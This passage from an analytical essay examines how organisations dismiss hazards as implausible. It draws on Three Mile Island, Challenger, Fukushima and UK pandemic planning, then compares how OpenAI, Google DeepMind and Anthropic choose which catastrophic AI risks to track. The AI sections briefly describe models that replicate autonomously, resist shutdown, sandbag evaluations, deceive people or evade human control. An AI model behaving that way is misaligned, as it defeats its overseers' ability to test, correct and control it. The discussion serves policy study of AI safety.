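The choice of scenarios matters in the same way in tests of AI systems. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates scenarios for testing AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs. Its developers analysed 170 unsafe episodes from 12 models and traced 143 of them to four causes. The most common, with 48 cases, was poor reasoning about who had the authority to approve an action. These counts cover only the scenarios that the system generated, so they exclude failures that occur only in other situations.

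If developers let a model decide which scenarios are realistic enough to run, the model's criteria for what is normal will limit which failures they find. They could check for this by running a random sample of the rejected scenarios to see whether any reveal new failures.

### Forecasting contests

The best evidence about current systems comes from contests in which people and AI systems assign probabilities to future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

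Only the best bots tied with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and individual professionals still took the top four places. But the tie is evidence against the claim that AI systems can't estimate the probability of a new event.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems in July 2026 were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

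*The copier line* points out that on those questions the forecasters were also shown the market price, which already sums up what other people think. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it.

A team looking for hazards has no such price to start from, and usually nobody has given it a question to answer either. A typical question in the spring contest was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Somebody had already decided that this was worth asking, and everyone would learn the answer on a known date. A good forecasting system might have given the hospital committee a sensible figure for the chance that a wrong date would lock its cabinets that year, but nobody thought to ask.

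Contests are also a weak test of how well forecasters judge very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds an average of (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to the forecaster's penalty. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. Yet a team that discards scenarios with a probability below 1 in 200 would wrongly drop the first event because of the tenfold error. Some other scoring rules penalize that error more heavily, but almost all of the penalty comes when the event happens, and a contest with a few hundred questions may include very few such cases.

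None of this shows that models are bad at thinking of new failures. AI tools have found many real flaws in curl that its developers had missed. Software is a favourable case, though, because the model can read the entire program and someone can test whether a suspected flaw is real. With a hospital or a power grid, much of the relevant information may never have been written down, and nobody can cause an accident to check whether a suspected risk is real.

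A fairer test of this ability would be to give a model the documents for a system as they stood before an accident, ask for a list of hazards, and check whether the list includes the cause. The accident would have to be more recent than the training data, since the model might otherwise reproduce the cause from that data. The testers would also have to limit the length of the list or count false alarms, because a model that listed everything would always include the cause.

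## What happened to hazard warnings that were set aside as implausible?

After a disaster, investigators can demand an organisation's memos and question its managers, so they often learn who knew about the danger beforehand and why nobody acted. Their reports contain the most detailed accounts of dismissed warnings. But they mostly cover warnings that proved right, because there is no inquiry when the predicted accident doesn't happen.

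The four cases below come from nuclear power, spaceflight and public health. In two of them, the tsunami defences at Fukushima and British pandemic planning, people failed to act in large part because the hazard seemed implausible. In the other two, schedules and divided responsibility probably mattered more.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve opened to relieve high pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. They also saw a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and feared the system was overfilling, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a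 minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core boiled dry. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the water running.

Almost the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency water. The incident did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

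Several people understood what this precursor meant. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, wrote in an internal memo that if the plant had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. In January 1978 an official at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox his own analysis that April and waited nine months for a reply. Nobody passed these warnings on to the companies running the plants.

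Divided responsibility explains what happened to these warnings better than disbelief does. The Commission's findings do not describe anyone rejecting them as far-fetched. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions for operators, which would have cost very little, but his request got lost inside the company. At Three Mile Island, the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background and no instructions on how to screen, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on the subject.

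A plausibility judgment may have played a part earlier, when the NRC licensed plants and concentrated on large breaks in the cooling pipes, paying too little attention to small leaks. Presumably the NRC assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could survive a small one. But a small leak can confuse operators, and it gives them time to make things worse. The utility and the NRC had also agreed that after a large break, hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment building for weeks. At Three Mile Island, a small leak led to enough hydrogen for a burn or explosion within ten hours.

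WASH-1400, a 1974 government study, had already shown that small breaks were much more likely than large ones and could do the same damage. The NRC had not used it systematically in its reviews.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Since 1982 NASA had listed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

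In July 1985, after a main seal failed on one flight and the seal behind it eroded, NASA restricted further launches until someone dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the restriction six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials who reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

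Managers at Mulloy's level believed there was "ample margin" to fly with eroded seals, provided the joints passed a leak test. They were judging how plausible a failure was, and every shuttle that returned with damaged seals seemed to support their judgment. The Presidential Commission describes how NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, at first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

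The day before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. One of them, Robert Ebeling, later recalled their concern that this was "way below our data base". In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). After a private discussion, its managers reversed the recommendation, although the engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall centre, had told the centre's director about the engineers' concerns but decided not to refer them to the shuttle programme's manager at the Johnson centre. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

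Roger Boisjoly, another of the engineers, testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed that evening. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but now the engineers had to prove that it was not. They could hardly do so, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold weather. That lack of data would normally have been a reason to wait, but with the burden reversed it became a reason to go ahead.

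The managers' confidence in the seals only partly explains the launch. NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year, which put pressure on everyone involved. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, so the way NASA divided responsibility mattered too.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. It knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated how high a tsunami would be if an earthquake like one that struck further north in 1896 occurred off Fukushima. Japan Press Weekly reports that the result was 8.4 to 15.7 metres, and that the company knew the plant was ready for only 5.7 metres.

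TEPCO later said it had made the calculation "without reasonable wave source models", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. The company's engineers had moved the source of the 1896 tsunami down the coast. Their standard model had no source off Fukushima because no such tsunami was known to have started there.

TEPCO asked Japan's society of civil engineers whether an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen off Fukushima, which was a reasonable question. But a gap in the historical record is weak evidence that a rare event can't happen. Suppose 400 years of reliable records contained no large tsunami from that stretch of sea. Counting zero as half an event, as the Westinghouse engineers did for solar flares, gives a chance of 1 in 800 per year, or about 5% over a plant's 40-year life. In 2008, TEPCO had also received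 a draft paper about a great tsunami that struck Japan's north-east coast in 869.

The company gave its results to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. An official at the meeting later said he had called for a quick response, but the government ordered no immediate action.

We can't tell how much TEPCO's doubts about the model influenced the decision. Accepting the result would have meant expensive building work, and a company that wanted to avoid the expense could have given the same explanation. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes how the criminal investigation and trials revealed the way management deferred its tsunami preparations, and discusses the politics behind the delay. The courts acquitted the executives, finding that they could not have been expected to foresee such a large tsunami.

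Referring a scenario for further study is usually better than dropping it, but the plant is no safer if nothing else changes in the meantime. TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions while it waited, such as fitting watertight doors or moving some backup generators to higher ground. Okuyama recommends a range of measures for this kind of problem.

### British pandemic planning

The British government prepares for emergencies using what it calls reasonable worst-case scenarios, each of which represents a group of risks. Before Covid-19, a scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible" and meet a likelihood threshold to be included. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the risk assessments consistently included only two scenarios for human infectious disease.

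| Assessment | Deaths, influenza pandemic | Deaths, other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The small figures came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. A government committee of experts had called another outbreak like it "likely" and "probable", but had warned that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health nevertheless based its worst case on SARS alone, as though the committee had given it an upper limit.

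By the end of 2023 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That is over 1,000 times the figure of 200, but far below the 820,000 in the influenza scenario, which assumed no countermeasures. So the government had considered a large enough pandemic, but had planned mainly to cope with the casualties, not to stop the disease from spreading. It assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough for other new diseases, and nobody had planned for one that might need tracing on a national scale.

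The risk assessments also stated repeatedly that the department had a national plan for dealing with SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, never received one, and is not satisfied that it ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the office responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it "did not realistically have the capacity" to develop several pandemic scenarios. As with the guidance software on Ariane 5, limited resources forced a cut, and a judgment about plausibility helped decide what to leave out. This is the clearest of the four examples of a plausibility filter, because the officials had explicit criteria in writing. However, the Inquiry mainly criticizes the absence of a scenario that nobody included, not the rejection of a particular warning.

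The Inquiry disagreed with some witnesses who called the pandemic a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. It pointed out that SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

### Judging warnings after the event

The members of an inquiry know what happened, which makes it hard for them to judge what people should have foreseen. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that it had ended in a particular way, then asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

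The commission on Three Mile Island may have been wrong to conclude from WASH-1400 that "such an accident should have been expected" in the 400 or more years that American reactors had run in total. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the study's estimates for such an accident ranged from 1 in 250 to 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. Over 400 reactor-years, the average would be 1.6 accidents at the top of that range but only 0.016 at the bottom, too few to expect one.

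Documents written before an accident are better evidence because their writers did not know the outcome. The memo about Davis-Besse described the same stuck valve and the same operator mistake more than a year in advance. Thiokol's engineers stated their temperature limit the night before the launch. The case against the British planners is also fairly strong by this standard, since the experts' caveat about SARS dates from 2013. But experts throughout the Western world had told governments that influenza was the greatest threat, and the Inquiry accepts that it still is.

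People also remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. The O-ring data show how misleading such selection can be. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident first plotted temperatures only for the seven flights whose seals had shown damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The danger from cold became visible only when the Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

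A collection of ignored warnings that preceded disasters, like the graph with only the damaged flights, leaves out the cases where nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often dismissing a warning was a mistake. Suppose a historian finds 40 disasters that followed a dismissed warning. If organisations dismissed 80 warnings over the same period, half of the dismissals were mistakes, but if they dismissed 40,000, only 1 in 1,000 was.

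Investigators can find a warning for almost any accident if they have enough old reports to search, so a vague warning is much less impressive than one like the Davis-Besse memo, which described the failure in detail and gave an actual example.

### Swine flu and the particle colliders

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population and asked Congress for $135 million.

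No pandemic came. Health workers had vaccinated about 40 million people when the programme stopped in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. Hansen and Tickner report that about one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million among the unvaccinated. The programme cost federal and local agencies more than $120 million, and the government later paid $83 million in compensation.

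The warning had been highly plausible because it fitted what experts believed about influenza. Major epidemics had struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle and another epidemic in 1977. Under a second theory, dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and it was nearly 60 years since 1918. Experts also believed a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. These patterns came from very few cases, so they were weaker evidence than they seemed.

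Even so, the decision may have been reasonable. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If mass vaccination would have averted half the economic cost of a similar pandemic, spending $135 million on it made sense if the chance of one was above about 7%, even without counting the lives saved. Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even in hindsight, that the decision was wrong.

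The handling of alternatives is easier to criticise. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a pandemic looked more likely. The committee never properly discussed this, although its head and a few others reportedly rejected the idea during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 the country had used only about a quarter of its doses before large outbreaks began. But the programme also continued after researchers in England exposed six volunteers to the virus and four developed only minor symptoms, and after a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease would be mild.

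The fears about particle colliders, by contrast, have not come true. Physicists studied the strangelets and black holes described earlier, concluded that the danger was negligible, and went ahead. The American collider began running in 2000 and the one near Geneva in 2008. Since nobody stopped the experiments, the main burden of the fears was the effort spent on safety reports and disputes.

Our survival through years of safe operation adds little to the physicists' case, because the objection that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about natural collisions applies here too. The reassurance comes mostly from the arguments about cosmic rays and dense stars, with the allowance for error that Ord and colleagues recommend. Those arguments make it fair to call the fears unfounded on present evidence.

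### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often claim that it produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume on early warnings. They collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real.

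| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu, the false alarms were a warning label for the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed risks, and that fear of them is misplaced.

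The review is useful evidence that critics' lists of overreactions are unreliable. Acid rain, for example, did harm some forests. But the count of four false alarms depends heavily on the definitions. If all 32 undecided cases were harmless and regulators had acted on them, there would be 36, or 41% of the list. Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

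Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to the classifications in an earlier version of the study, which covered the same number of cases. He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms, but argued that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", sometimes by treating a deliberately cautious regulatory assumption as a measurement or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Such criteria could make a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms. The final list also includes monosodium glutamate, a common food additive that regulators still allow, among the real risks. Hansen and Tickner admit that the classification is partly subjective, but are confident that the list contains few false alarms.

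Leaving out alarms that led to no regulation also hides some of the harm that false alarms do. No health agency acted on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, and large studies found no link. But some British parents refused the vaccine, and vaccination rates fell for a time.

Three Mile Island itself is on the list because critics say the United States overreacted by ceasing to build nuclear plants. Hansen and Tickner reply that orders had already fallen sharply before the accident, mainly for economic reasons, and that radioactive waste was also a concern. Their answer seems fair, but it shows how hard it is to call a policy a true or false alarm when people had several reasons for it.

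More careful classification wouldn't fix the sample, because most of the 88 cases came from a few critics' publications. The review can show how often those critics were right, but not how often precautions in general prove unnecessary, since nobody would have written about most of the minor ones. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false alarms are rare because regulators try hard to avoid them. If so, regulators who relaxed their standards could expect more false alarms.

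### How often do the filters fail?

The American nuclear industry comes closer than most to a complete list of warnings, because plant operators must report unusual events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* describes a search through about 19,400 summaries of such reports from 1969 to 1979. The analysts chose 529 for detailed review, according to NRC minutes from 1983, and judged that 169, fewer than 1 in 100 of all the summaries, were precursors to a possible severe accident. The NRC later listed the 52 most significant.

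These figures help explain how people could overlook a precursor like Davis-Besse. They also suggest that most reports were not signs of disaster and did not need an urgent response. But the analysts also screened the reports, and may have missed precursors whose summaries left out an important detail. The figures also don't show how many of the 169 the plants or the regulator had dismissed at the time, or why. Measuring how often a filter fails would require a record of the warnings, the decisions about them and what happened afterwards, including for dismissed warnings. The developers of EPSS have something like this for software flaws, but nobody has it for the warnings in this section.

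A few well-documented failures can show that a particular way of reasoning is unsafe. Nuclear regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks, but a small leak destroyed a reactor core. British planners assumed that an influenza pandemic could represent all pandemics, but a coronavirus required measures they had not prepared. Either case is enough to refute the assumption that planning for one severe scenario always covers the others. Estimating how often it does would also require counting the small leaks that operators handled without trouble and the outbreaks that existing plans contained.

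## How do AI developers choose which catastrophic risks to track?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules for choosing which emergencies to plan for, as British officials did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with a published safety policy for such models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In a typical policy, a company names a few kinds of catastrophe, describes how capable a model would have to be to make each one a serious danger, and lists the precautions it would then take. If the policy doesn't name a kind of catastrophe, the company has made no commitment to test for it.

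OpenAI's policy is a good one to examine closely because the company has published its selection criteria and given reasons for several exclusions.

### Five criteria

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so version 2 is still the one to consult.

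The framework is about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an AI capability closely if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that the most advanced AI makes possible |
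| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm |
| Net new | Without advanced AI, nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools from about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent it |

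In 2025 OpenAI chose three areas to track: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development if a model reaches Critical.

A risk counts as "plausible" here if there is a mechanism by which it could happen, regardless of how probable it is. OpenAI considers likelihood only later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release. Because this first criterion is so easy to meet, most discarded risks probably fail one of the other four, which together can exclude many more real risks than any one of them would alone.

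OpenAI insists that the risks it tracks be measurable because it decides when to add safeguards by comparing test results with thresholds. But whether a good test exists depends partly on how much work people have put into designing one, so a risk can fail this criterion just because it is new or neglected.

Under the fourth criterion, an old kind of attack still counts as new if AI lets less skilled people carry it out or makes it much cheaper. The fixed comparison date also helps developers notice risk that builds up gradually. If each of ten successive models multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.1, together they multiply it by about 2.6. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one could miss this increase, because no single release would look alarming.

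OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

An engineered pandemic can meet the fifth criterion even though it would take months to spread, because people might have no way to stop it. A slow-building harm that people could still reverse would not meet it, presumably because they would have time to respond. This assumes that somebody notices and understands what is happening. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to respond, but they misunderstood the problem and their actions made the accident worse.

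### Autonomous replication, nuclear weapons and persuasion

The first version of the framework had a Model Autonomy category, which OpenAI split up in 2025. The company put self-improvement on the tracked list but left off autonomous replication, explaining that the threat model is "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI uses the term autonomous replication for a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm.

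This probably means that autonomous replication fails the measurability requirement. The early part of a pathway is easy to describe: a model copies itself to rented computers, earns money to pay for them and avoids being switched off. It is much less clear how this would then kill thousands of people, and so which abilities a test should look for. But the more detail OpenAI requires before it calls a threat model mature, the closer it comes to requiring the results of research that tracking the risk would encourage.

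The definition also excludes any case in which the model uses an ability that OpenAI already tracks. A model that escaped by hacking, for example, would come under cybersecurity. This avoids duplicate work, but it leaves only the rather odd cases in which a model spreads and does enormous damage without serious hacking, biological expertise or self-improvement. Unsurprisingly, the threat model for these cases seems underdeveloped.

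OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of tracked risks in 2025, for two reasons. First, a nuclear weapon is very hard to build, because much of the necessary expertise is classified and the builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment. Second, OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

The difficulty of building a nuclear weapon is evidence about the risk itself, because controls on fissile material give some protection however much a model knows. Secrecy about weapon design only shows that OpenAI is limited in what it can find out. If the company can't check whether a model has pieced together classified knowledge, it can't rule that out. OpenAI says it will consult US national security officials, who may be able to run tests that it cannot. That seems sensible, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether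 anyone has run them.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. It argues that many of the problems persuasion poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence but doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It instead lists other measures, including a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, investigations of influence operations, and support for state laws on identifying the origin of AI-generated content.

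Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, since propaganda is a familiar cause of mass violence. It is also at least partly measurable. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) cites one study in which GPT-4 persuaded people in debates as well as humans did, and another in which larger models were more persuasive. However, a test of whether a chatbot can shift someone's opinion may not closely track the potential for thousands of deaths. Persuasion might also fail on novelty, since propagandists managed without AI, or on speed, since public opinion usually changes gradually and can change back.

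In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but finds OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He points to the Critical threshold in version 1, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Labels on AI-generated content would do little against such a system. A threshold is meant to help developers detect when such a system appears, so replying that none exists yet would not answer the objection.

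### What happens to the risks that fail

Autonomous replication and nuclear weapons became Research Categories, OpenAI's term for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop the threat models, work on better tests, share summaries of its findings where feasible and review each category periodically. This is much better than dropping a risk, because someone remains responsible for it and can review new evidence about it.

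A Research Category has no High or Critical threshold, so a model that became good at autonomous replication would not automatically trigger safeguards under that heading. The only response OpenAI lists is to convert the category into a tracked one.

Some other Research Categories have more immediate effects. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, the company will either use a testing method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's ability. Another is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes tricking people where necessary, so the framework still covers a form of persuasion as one step in another threat model.

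OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is harder to understand because Research Categories exist for capabilities that fail the five criteria. Failing them explains why persuasion isn't tracked, but not why it isn't a Research Category. Mowshowitz reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended restoring persuasion at least to that level. A model's output carries little weight, but the suggestion is good. To justify leaving persuasion out, OpenAI would need to argue that it has no real potential to contribute to severe harm, or that the company's other work makes a Research Category unnecessary. OpenAI's explanation is closer to the second argument.

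Tracking a risk does not guarantee safety either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the AI Lab Watch blog, calls version 2 clearly better than version 1 and praises it for covering models inside the company that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. But the review objects that OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

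### A second list, written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate policy for meeting legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 28 May 2026 and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

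The newer policy covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count under this policy but fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of casualties.

"Foreseeable" is closer to the everyday sense of "plausible" than to OpenAI's test of mechanism, because what people can foresee depends on what they know. The Japanese courts acquitted TEPCO's executives on similar grounds. Such an argument might also excuse an AI developer that had never studied a danger, though a court could ask what a careful company would have investigated. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but OpenAI gives no probability for either word.

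The policy covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The safety chapter of the EU Code requires developers who sign it to assess the same four. So OpenAI, which had removed manipulation from its own framework thirteen months earlier, included it again in a document written for regulators. OpenAI describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference.

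The return of manipulation as a category has had a limited effect so far. For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of model capability. For manipulation, it has no tiers and says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. This may be right for influence operations, which investigators can spot from how people use a model. Monitoring would offer less protection against a model that was dangerously persuasive from the day of its release.

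Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At the first tier, a model can complete complicated tasks but deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. At the third tier, a model outperforms leading experts and can evade human control without being reliably detected. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. They partly overlap with autonomous replication in the older framework, but they give the company levels to compare a model with.

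The EU standard is broader than California's focus on deaths and property. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes a template for companies writing these policies, and the November version draws mainly on the EU Code (METR, 2025). An earlier version defines systemic risks as those that "could reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm" to people's health, safety or security, to their basic rights, or to society as a whole (METR, 2025). Under that wording, a campaign that corrupted an election could qualify without killing anyone. METR does not believe its November template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company can satisfy a legal checklist and still run a serious risk.

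### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it considers a wide range of risks and selects the areas where early research suggests that significant or severe harm is "most likely to arise". The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's five criteria. For each area, the company analyses the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level, which works much like OpenAI's thresholds.

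Likelihood therefore affects the selection earlier than it does at OpenAI. A rare but devastating path could be left out because it is not one of the main ones. Readers can't tell how often this happens, since the framework lists the chosen areas but not the rejected ones.

DeepMind added manipulation to the risks it tracks five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition builds on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. A model reaches the Critical Capability Level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably result. DeepMind calls this level exploratory.

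DeepMind also notes that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. These points resemble OpenAI's fifth criterion and its argument for societal solutions, but DeepMind uses them to argue against the most expensive security measures while still tracking the risk. This seems the better use, because slow harm and good social defences are reasons to spend less on a danger, but a company can't use them to predict whether its next model will be much more persuasive than the last.

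In April 2026 DeepMind added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own circumstances. These levels trigger a lighter version of the usual assessment, so the company can now formally assess a risk before it reaches the severe level.

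| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Research Category | Included, threat models in development | Included |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included, no tiers yet | Included, exploratory level |
| Loss of control | Partly tracked, through self-improvement | Included, tiers mostly exploratory | Included, through levels for stealth and for AI research |
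| Scale of harm | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | "Significant" or "severe" |

A member of the research group GovAI reviews these changes in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomes the earlier levels but complains that DeepMind does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The reviewer would also like DeepMind to justify its choice of levels better.

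Anthropic relies more heavily on published reports. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the precautions each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's safety work, and rules for Risk Reports and their external review. An April change lets the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board request these reviews and requires it to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log.

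External review could help Anthropic choose which risks to track, provided that reviewers may look beyond the risks the company chose to write about. A reviewer who reads the company's whole argument about risk is better able to ask why something is missing than a reader who sees only a list of categories.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

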